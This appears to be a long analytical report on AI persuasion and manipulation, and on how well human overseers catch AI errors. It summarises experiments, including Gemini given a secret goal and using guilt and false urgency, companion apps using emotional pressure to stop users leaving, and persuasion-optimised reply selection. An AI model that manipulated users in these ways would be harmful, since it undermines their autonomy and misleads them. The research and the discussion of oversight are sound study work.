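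Political persuasion is harder to classify. If a misleading conversation raises someone's support for a policy by ten points, that person has probably suffered no harm that an authority could measure, though a million such conversations before an election might cause measurable harm. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible a harm is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, still finds the notion of significant harm ambiguous. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly, partly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A system's legality under Article 5 is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't manipulate people.

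According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the EU AI Act's general exclusions for research, testing and development also apply to the prohibited practices. A laboratory can therefore build a manipulative chatbot to study it, and the study's participants must rely mainly on informed consent and the research ethics committee for protection.

### What makes conversational AI persuasive

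Calling a technique manipulative does not show that it works. A patient might recognise a guilt trip and still decide for herself. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. Most experiments on AI have measured how far people change their minds, which is a simpler outcome.

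*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

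Opinions moved by 8.3 points when the researchers simply told the models to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when they told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence. Arguments tailored to a listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did "deep canvassing", a technique in which campaigners draw out a person's own experiences and share stories.

Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained one model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, another model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to change their mind the most. This method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of freely available models. With it, a model small enough to run on a laptop was about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

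The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For a newer version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% under instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, and nearly 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate.

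The inaccuracies themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the inaccuracies arose because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones.

The amount of information an AI provides seems to matter most to how persuasive it is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI moved opinions 4.1 points further than elite debaters who had practised against it, but the two did equally well when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were unreliable, since how strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

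Most of this is persuasion, though some of it is poor. The models offered reasons that participants could question. Someone who can't check 22 claims in nine minutes can't weigh them well, but a voter listening to a well-briefed politician has a similar problem. Choosing among 12 replies is a clearer case of manipulation on Klenk's definition, because the method selected each reply for its predicted effect on the participant's opinion, with no separate preference for true replies.

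Personal data seem to add less to AI's persuasiveness than many people fear. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received details about them, such as their age, education and political affiliation. EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* gives results from an earlier version of the experiment with 820 participants. People who debated GPT-4 with access to their details had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. If the human opponent had a 50% chance of success, GPT-4's would be about 65%.

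That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Without personal details, GPT-4 still did better than humans, though by much less. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with and without personal information, the difference was only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. The Zurich team did not detect a benefit either. The stronger evidence suggests that personalisation adds little to a single political conversation, but it doesn't rule out larger effects when a system knows someone well.

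### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

AI can also change people's beliefs in ways that leave them better informed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

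The researchers had instructed the model to change each participant's mind, and it tailored its argument closely to that person. Few people would call this manipulation, because the participants received relevant evidence that they could check. A later experiment with 955 people (Boissin et al., 2025) found that such conversations worked about equally well whether the researchers described the model as an AI or as a human expert. This suggests that the evidence itself persuaded people, rather than their trust in a machine.

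In their 2026 experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could strengthen people's belief in a theory about as effectively as it could weaken it. But it became much worse at promoting the theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. A developer can therefore reduce this risk by giving a model the same instruction, though the model will lose some persuasive power.

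### Google DeepMind's attempt to measure manipulation

Experiments on persuasion rarely count how often a model tries to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies that did, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal of moving them towards one side. In roughly half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the rest, they gave it the goal without these tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

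In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked it to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when they had not. A model can therefore use manipulative tactics when it is given only a goal. An automated judge identified the tactics, so these percentages depend on what it classified as, for example, an appeal to fear.

The extra manipulation made little difference to what people did. On policy and investments, participants who talked to the model were generally more likely to change their views than those who read the cards, but the version with manipulative instructions was rarely more effective than the version without them. In the health studies, people who talked to the model without those instructions were less likely than card readers to become more confident in their existing preference.

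Some tactics may backfire. People tended to change less in the direction Gemini was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it vilified other groups. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Gemini may also have used guilt mostly with people who were already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive efficacy", because ordinary arguments could have contributed to the change. A conversation also differs from a set of cards in many ways besides manipulation. Their study is good evidence that the model tried to manipulate people and that talking to it influenced them, but little evidence that the manipulation caused the influence.

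### Companion apps that pressure users to stay

The evidence is stronger for companion apps, whose users chat with an artificial friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user for a few messages and then sent a farewell, 200 times per app. Five of the apps, including Replika and Character.ai, answered an average of 37.4% of farewells with some form of emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a mental health app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

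Some replies made the user feel that she was leaving too soon, or that the companion would suffer without her. Others ignored the farewell or described physically holding her back. The pressure began after only four exchanges, so it was not a response to a long relationship. The audit does not show whether the companies designed the replies or the underlying models had learned to write them. All five apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which gives their makers a reason to leave such replies in place.

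De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When Jessie replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Every form of pressure kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

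Participants stayed because the hint of something unsaid made them curious, or because clingy or controlling replies made some of them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote again after such a reply. In about three quarters of these, participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too."

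In a separate study of 1,137 people, the reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm made participants much more inclined to stop using the app. The curiosity hook did not have this effect, although participants recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic was among the least resented, so a company that waited for complaints would probably keep using it.

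These replies come closer to manipulation than anything in the political experiments. "I exist solely for you" is false and encourages unwarranted guilt, so it fits Noggle's definition. The curiosity hook gives the user no reason to stay beyond the suspense it has created. If a company keeps such replies because they lengthen sessions, the replies also fit Klenk's definition. This experiment was also partly artificial, because the researchers told people when to say goodbye, and some may have been happy to continue. An extra minute and a half is a small effect, far below the harm that Article 5 requires, though the European Commission gives a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent as an example of possible significant harm.

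### Telling people about the AI and its aims

The people who stayed to reassure Jessie knew that she was a chatbot, so knowing that one is talking to a machine does not remove the influence. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy messages that were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their views. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that deceptive techniques may still distort people's behaviour in some cases despite a notice that they are dealing with AI.

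People may need to know what the AI is trying to do. Psychologists have long found that people tend to resist persuasion more when they are warned about it first, and there is some evidence that this applies to AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, and first told some of them that it was biased against their party. The warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28%. It would have helped people resist a misleading model, but here it made them more likely to keep their mistaken beliefs. A vague warning can make people distrust good evidence, so it would be better to tell them what the developer has instructed the model to argue for.

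Participants in the DeepMind studies didn't learn of the model's goal until afterwards, so those studies can't show how much the secrecy mattered. Researchers could easily test this by telling half the participants the goal in advance. If the model still influenced those participants, its influence would not depend on secrecy, though it could exploit a weakness that people can't resist.

Disclosure is useful even if it changes nobody's mind. A user who knows that a chatbot's maker profits from longer conversations can decide whether to use it at all, and a journalist or regulator can ask questions. But disclosure doesn't replace designing a chatbot that lets people end a conversation.

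### Whether the fears are overstated

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that people exaggerate the danger of misinformation from generative AI. In their view, falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce, but had limited influence because few people wanted them, so more or better falsehoods would change little. Newer models have since proved more persuasive than human experts, but demand still matters because a persuasive chatbot has no effect on people who never use it.

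Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, demanding political conversations outside a paid survey. The small effect that Velez and colleagues found in everyday chatbot use supports that doubt. The effects also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months later. AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but a few months later the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

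A shift of 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote if a campaign could get enough people to talk to its chatbot, but that is hard to do. Companion apps don't have this problem because their users come back on their own, often for company they can't easily find elsewhere. The argument that the fears are overstated is therefore stronger for political persuasion than for apps that pressure people who are trying to leave.

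### What researchers owe the people they try to persuade

Researchers need experiments like these to learn what AI can do, but the experiments can mislead or manipulate people. When researchers ask for consent, they can usually warn participants about persuasion and falsehoods without revealing the topic or the technique.

Researchers studying AI persuasion should use no more falsehood or pressure than their research question requires. A study of how facts persuade can instruct the model to use accurate ones, as the work on conspiracy theories shows. Akbulut and colleagues had a better reason to deceive participants because they were studying manipulation, and they invented the charities, funds and supplements so that nobody would suffer a real loss. To protect the deception, they also prohibited participants from leaving the browser window. This prevented participants from looking anything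 up, which is one of the few defences people have against a false claim outside the laboratory.

After a study that manipulates people, researchers have to repair what harm they can. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. A quiz shows that participants have understood the explanation, but not that they have dropped the belief. Costello and colleagues did more for the people they had persuaded of a conspiracy theory, with a corrective conversation that reversed the new beliefs.

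Political studies need a different remedy. If a participant changed her mind because of a good argument, researchers should not try to change it back. But in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models made roughly 89,000 claims that the fact-checker did not rate as accurate, and more than a third of the effect of one model's conversations remained after a month. Participants cannot work out which claims to disregard from a general statement that some information may have been wrong. Researchers could use an automated fact-checker to send each participant a list of the doubtful claims in her own conversation.

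Researchers also have duties to people outside the study. The team that tested AI against elite debaters published its measurements but only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, does not allow them to share the rest, because the transcripts often contain personal data and someone could use them to train more persuasive models. This makes the work harder for others to check, but the earlier experiments had shown that such transcripts can be used to train a model to persuade.

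Pressure to stay is difficult to study because participants have a right to leave whenever they like. De Freitas and colleagues kept a prominent button on the screen so that participants could end the conversation whatever Jessie said. They also paid people for the extra minutes, but did not mention the payment beforehand so that nobody would stay for the money.

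## Do human overseers catch the errors?

Suppose a university uses an AI system to decide 1,000 applications for hardship grants, and the system gets 50 wrong. A member of staff reviews every decision. She corrects 20 of the errors (40%) but also overturns 28 or 29 of the 950 correct decisions (3%). The university ends up with 58 or 59 wrong decisions instead of 50.

Let *e* be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. The errors she corrects outnumber the ones she introduces only if:

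*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, it makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if *c* is more than 19 times *w*. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors must therefore overturn no more than about 2% of the correct decisions. The reviewer in the example helps only if the AI is wrong in more than about 7% of cases. If the AI got 200 cases wrong, she would reduce the errors to 144, but if it got 10 wrong, she would more than triple them.

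The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. Refusing a grant to a student who can't pay her rent is worse than giving one to a student who could have managed without it. If the university had its reviewer check only refusals, all the reviewer's mistakes would be grants to people who didn't qualify. The university might accept several of those mistakes for each wrongful refusal the reviewer caught.

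To find out whether oversight works, researchers need to know both *c* and *w*. Many experiments measure only how people respond to wrong outputs.

### Teachers and a mark that was plainly wrong

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a piece of student work. The teachers had a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8 out of 10, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers randomly varied whether they said the mark came from a human colleague or an AI grading system.

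Each teacher then gave their own mark. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair one if the suggestion was attributed to a colleague, and 1.59 points if it was attributed to the AI. The gap was therefore about 14% larger with the AI label, or 22% larger (0.30 points) after the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was imprecise, and the AI label could have narrowed the gap by up to 0.6 points or widened it by up to 0.4.

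The label mattered less than the teachers' general reluctance to move away from 5. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points out. On average, teachers corrected only about half of the error when the mark was too harsh, and little more than a third when it was too generous, although they could almost read the correct mark off the checklist. Some may have thought the student deserved credit for effort.

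Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh AI mark stand because strictness made the system look competent. The evidence for this is weak, since teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions and gave these ratings after marking the work. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they are no reason to assume that people who are confident with technology make better overseers.

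Each teacher reviewed one piece of work, and the suggested mark was always wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how often teachers would change a correct mark to a wrong one, or how they would review the AI's marks after it had been right many times. No real student received the marks. Real grading also has no checklist, and Goulas and colleagues point out that the added uncertainty could make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgment.

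### Accepting wrong answers

Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A nurse makes an error of omission if a dashboard marks a patient as low risk and she misses a problem because she doesn't look at the chart. Both kinds reduce the share of the machine's errors that an overseer corrects.

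*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worried they were about ten past intensive-care patients. Good raters worried more about the patients who had needed emergency attention than about the others. Participants separated the two groups 53% to 67% better than they did unaided when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that they could no longer tell the groups apart, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the patients who had not needed emergency attention.

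The AI did badly on some cases that the participants found easy when they worked alone, so in principle they could have corrected its errors. Instead, its misleading predictions led them to misjudge patients they would otherwise have judged correctly.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles, and about two thirds could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to others.

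People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. People with access were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

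Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The term probably overstates what happened. More than half of the unaided answers were also wrong, so some people who followed the chatbot would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Others presumably asked because they were stuck, which would make it hard for them to catch an error. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because access to the chatbot was assigned at random.

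In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, and they did worse. Among participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles it got wrong was 20.4% without the limit and 12.1% with it. An overseer with less than a minute per case has a similar problem.

*Bias in the Loop*, published in the Harvard Data Science Review, tested a task closer to ordinary office work. Using the original tables, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and accepted or flagged each one. When they also had to type in the correct figure for each one they flagged, they flagged fewer and accepted more errors. People who had been sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. A bonus for accuracy made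 no meaningful difference, and neither did seeing the AI succeed or fail on the first three tables.

An organisation can easily act on the typing result by letting reviewers flag a doubtful decision with one click and having someone else correct it.

### Rejecting right answers

Besides deferring to machines that are wrong (automation bias), people also overrule machines that are right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and sometimes saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They were right 68.9% of the time without the estimate and 72.3% with it. The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, so giving people the final say made the result slightly less accurate.

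When GPT-4o was confident, participants would have done better to copy it. Their main mistake was trusting themselves too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study involving some of the same researchers found the reverse in professional radiologists, who judged their own abilities fairly well but gave the AI's advice too little weight. Training people to doubt themselves might therefore help amateurs but do little for specialists.

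In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and the risk that a defendant would be rearrested. Across the datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and they had initially disagreed, and they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

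These figures imply that, in 1,000 average cases, people disagreed with a correct AI about 210 times and overruled it in 139 of those cases. They disagreed with a wrong AI about 130 times and overruled it in 104. If they kept every answer that already matched the AI's, giving them the final say added about 35 errors per 1,000 cases compared with using the AI alone. The results varied a lot across datasets, and in some of them people with AI advice did better than the AI.

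These people hardly deferred to the AI. They may have resisted because they had already formed a view, whereas many of the puzzle solvers went to the chatbot for an answer. If so, the common practice of making reviewers record their own judgement first protects them from copying the AI's errors but may also make them less willing to correct their own.

Reviewers may also reject good advice to avoid looking dependent on it. In the *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) experiment, workers received recommendations from an AI that was 85% accurate, which was better than any of them could do alone. With its help, all of them improved and some exceeded 85%. But when others could see how much they relied on the AI, one in four of the workers who would otherwise have beaten it failed to do so.

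### Results from hundreds of experiments

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. Most of the systems were not generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of advanced AI, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both. One would expect this, since a weaker system leaves more errors to correct and fewer correct answers to spoil. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy in decisions and gain in creative work. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall gain or loss.

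In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, which covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the person and the AI working alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be about 5 points higher than people alone and 3 or 4 points lower than the better of the two.

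The 2024 analysis put the loss at 0.23, but the difference doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI, because the two analyses cover different technology and almost entirely different studies. The new estimate could also plausibly be as low as 0.18. The agents may have misread some papers, too. The researchers checked 30 at each stage and call this a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

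Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that a tool helps its users, but not whether people using the tool do better than the tool alone. A university that wants to know whether its human reviewer adds anything needs to compare the AI's results with and without the reviewer.

The benchmark is demanding because an organisation can choose the better of people or AI working alone only if it knows in advance which is better. Many of the experiments also involved people using AI to do a task, rather than checking its decisions. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work. This finding is exploratory, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but it suggests giving overseers their own task instead of asking them to repeat the AI's.

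### Warnings, feedback and explanations

Telling people that the AI makes mistakes is the easiest remedy, and it sometimes works. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had participants play doctors who diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contains more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave correct recommendations for every type of sample except one, which it always got wrong.

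In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misjudged 29% of the samples it got wrong. Those who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misjudged 13%. Those who had read that 80% were correct misjudged 20%, which did not differ significantly from either group. The warning that 20% were wrong did not increase errors on the other samples, so it seems to have raised *c* without raising *w*. The students given no information later estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, so they had noticed how often it was wrong but still followed some of its wrong recommendations.

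In the second experiment, a general reminder that AI can be biased and make mistakes also cut these errors from about 30% to 17%. In the third, the reminder made no significant difference while the AI was on. People with the reminder misjudged 32% of the critical samples, and people without it misjudged 35%. A group that worked without the AI misjudged only 4%.

The last figure is the most informative because the task was easy. Participants only had to see which colour was more common, and nearly all of them could do so before a machine suggested a wrong answer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which amounts to something like this reminder. On this evidence, such a reminder sometimes halves the errors people accept and sometimes has almost no effect.

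Feedback looks more promising. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave told some participants after each puzzle whether they had been right, and paid them 20 cents for each correct answer, with the chance of a larger prize. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and its right answers 7.8% of the time, compared with 12.4%. Even on the generous assumption that every rejection of a wrong answer led to the right one, people in the control group would have done better than the chatbot only if it was wrong more than 38% of the time. With payment and feedback, that threshold falls to about 16%.

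The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback may account for most of the effect, since the bonus in *Bias in the Loop* achieved little without it. But overseers seldom get feedback. The staff member who reviews grants may never learn which of her reversals were mistakes. The university could let her practise on old applications that a panel has since examined closely, and tell her the answer after each one.

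Explanations have helped overseers less than their popularity suggests. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they did not significantly change how well people performed with AI. In the nursing experiment, notes that highlighted relevant data did not significantly change the effect of the AI's predictions. Berger and colleagues found that expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with plain advice. An explanation helps an overseer if she can check it against something, such as a figure in a table. Otherwise, a fluent explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing, and some studies have found that explanations increase reliance on bad advice. Vaccaro and colleagues do find in their update that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its output, so explanations from newer systems may be more useful, although this result doesn't show that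 they help people catch errors.

### Keeping the human judgement independent

Another approach is to stop showing people the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer decides between them.

The researchers tested the use of a tiebreaker by recombining the judgements in their ten datasets. It was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. In disagreements where the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people given its advice did. But where the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people given its advice. In 1,000 average cases, the tiebreaker would overrule the AI about 61 times when it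 was right and about 61 times when it was wrong, so roughly as many answers would be correct as with the AI alone.

The method therefore recovers most of the accuracy that people lose when they disagree with an AI's advice, while a person still supports every final decision. It needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It also lets through more of the AI's errors: when the AI was wrong, the method was right 12 percentage points less often than people with advice. A hospital mainly worried about rare, serious AI mistakes might reasonably prefer to have people decide with advice, even though that is less accurate overall. Nobody in these datasets worked under the new arrangement, so it is unclear how carefully people would judge if they knew that someone else would settle any disagreement.

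When a person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody seeks a third opinion. An organisation can reduce this risk by choosing reviewers who are likely to notice different things from the AI, and by having its most experienced staff settle disagreements.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Agarwal and colleagues tested a simpler division of labour, in which GPT-4o judged whether statements were true when it was confident and people judged the rest with its estimate in view. People received a statement only if GPT-4o put the probability that it was true between 33% and 69%. This arrangement scored 74.9%, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o alone and 72.3% when people judged every statement with its help.

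The gain comes from having people judge the statements the AI is unsure about. When GPT-4o put the probability at 50%, its own guess would have been no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. With the AI's estimate hidden from them, the score was 74.7%, hardly different from when they could see it. In this task, almost all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, rather than from showing people the AI's estimate.

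This works only if the AI's confidence matches how often it is right. The researchers had used thousands of statements with known answers to adjust GPT-4o's estimates, so that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. A university with a new grants system has no such data. Even with good estimates, some confident decisions will be wrong, and nobody will review them. The student whose marks fell while she nursed her dying father might never reach a reviewer, because the records that make the model confident contain nothing about him.

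The university could partly guard against this by also sending its reviewer a random sample of confident decisions. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) develops a more systematic version for organisations that can make only a fixed number of human checks and don't know where their AI is unreliable. An algorithm uses the checks made so far to learn which tasks need more.

### Oversight at work

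Laboratory participants usually know less about a case than the people who do the job, but a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study experienced staff. Workers on the county's child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a computer-generated risk score. For a time, the fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

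The workers had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence to check the score against. This is probably one reason they did better than many people in experiments, who often see little beyond what the AI has already used. The study is encouraging, but it concerns a fault in the score's input data. Staff may find it harder to notice errors when a model works as intended but is wrong about a certain kind of family.

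Reviewers' independent judgement may also weaken as they use an AI system. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 case study in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, apparently without meaning to. Reviewers who have adopted a system's patterns will tend to miss the errors those patterns cause.

Less is known about people who supervise AI agents. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is a reason to measure how well oversight works instead of relying on overseers' own assessments.

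Human review works less well for agents than for single decisions. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to rearrange a conference and gets one of them wrong. If the grants reviewer had to approve each step and was as accurate as before, she would have a 40% chance of catching the mistake and would wrongly stop about six good steps. Each interruption takes time, and a needless change could cause problems later in the task. This is another reason to require her approval only for the few steps that are hard to reverse.

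### When the AI is better than its overseer

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their fact-checking results would change with a much stronger model. GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to the web, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best arrangement would still send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy gain over the AI alone would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every statement and could see Sol's estimate, accuracy would be 83.0%, more than three points below Sol alone.

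These predictions assume that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. People might learn to trust a better model more, and they would then do less harm to its correct answers but also catch fewer of its errors.

It also becomes harder to tell whether the reviewer or the system is right. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. A reviewer who "corrected" Sol on those 12 might have been marked right for introducing an error. To measure *c* and *w* for a system this accurate, an organisation needs better answers than those it used to judge weaker systems.

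Overseers can still be useful when a system outperforms them. Every worker in *Barriers to AI Adoption* was less accurate than the AI, but some still improved on it because they were right about different cases and knew when to defer to it. Such differences last longest when overseers have information that the system lacks. One of the Greek teachers asked whether an AI could perceive "special circumstances, such as a student's absence due to illness". Even a better model couldn't account for the illness unless someone gave it that information.

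If an overseer sees the same evidence as a more accurate AI system, having her check every decision will usually add errors. She is more useful if she sees only the cases that are likely to be wrong, and the people affected can help find these by appealing. Suppose that 40 of the 50 errors in the grants example are wrongful refusals, and that 30 of those students appeal, along with 60 whom the AI rightly refused. One in three of the decisions she reviews is now wrong, instead of one in 20. With the same abilities as before, she corrects 12 of the 30 errors and wrongly grants about two of the other appeals. This leaves the university with about 40 errors instead of 50. She will probably do better, because the students who appeal can give her information the AI didn't have.

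## Does ordinary use weaken people's agency?

Most people use AI for their own work, health and relationships, whereas an overseer checks a machine's decisions about other people. Suppose a man who has quarrelled with his sister asks a chatbot every evening how to answer her messages, and sends what it writes. He chose the chatbot, he enjoys using it, and nobody has deceived him, but a year later he doesn't write to anyone in his family without it.

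If he has lost some agency, he lost it despite consenting at every step. A ban on manipulation wouldn't have prevented the loss, because the chatbot did only what he asked. People who hold the design view would say its developers should have built it to help him find his own words. People who hold the institutional view would want the company to study such effects before releasing the chatbot to millions. But perhaps he has only handed over a chore he dislikes, as other people hand their tax returns to an accountant. In that case, a chatbot that refused to write the messages would override a good choice.

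### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers considered a conversation disempowering to the extent that it made a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. Transcripts seldom show what someone values, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that make such an outcome more likely.

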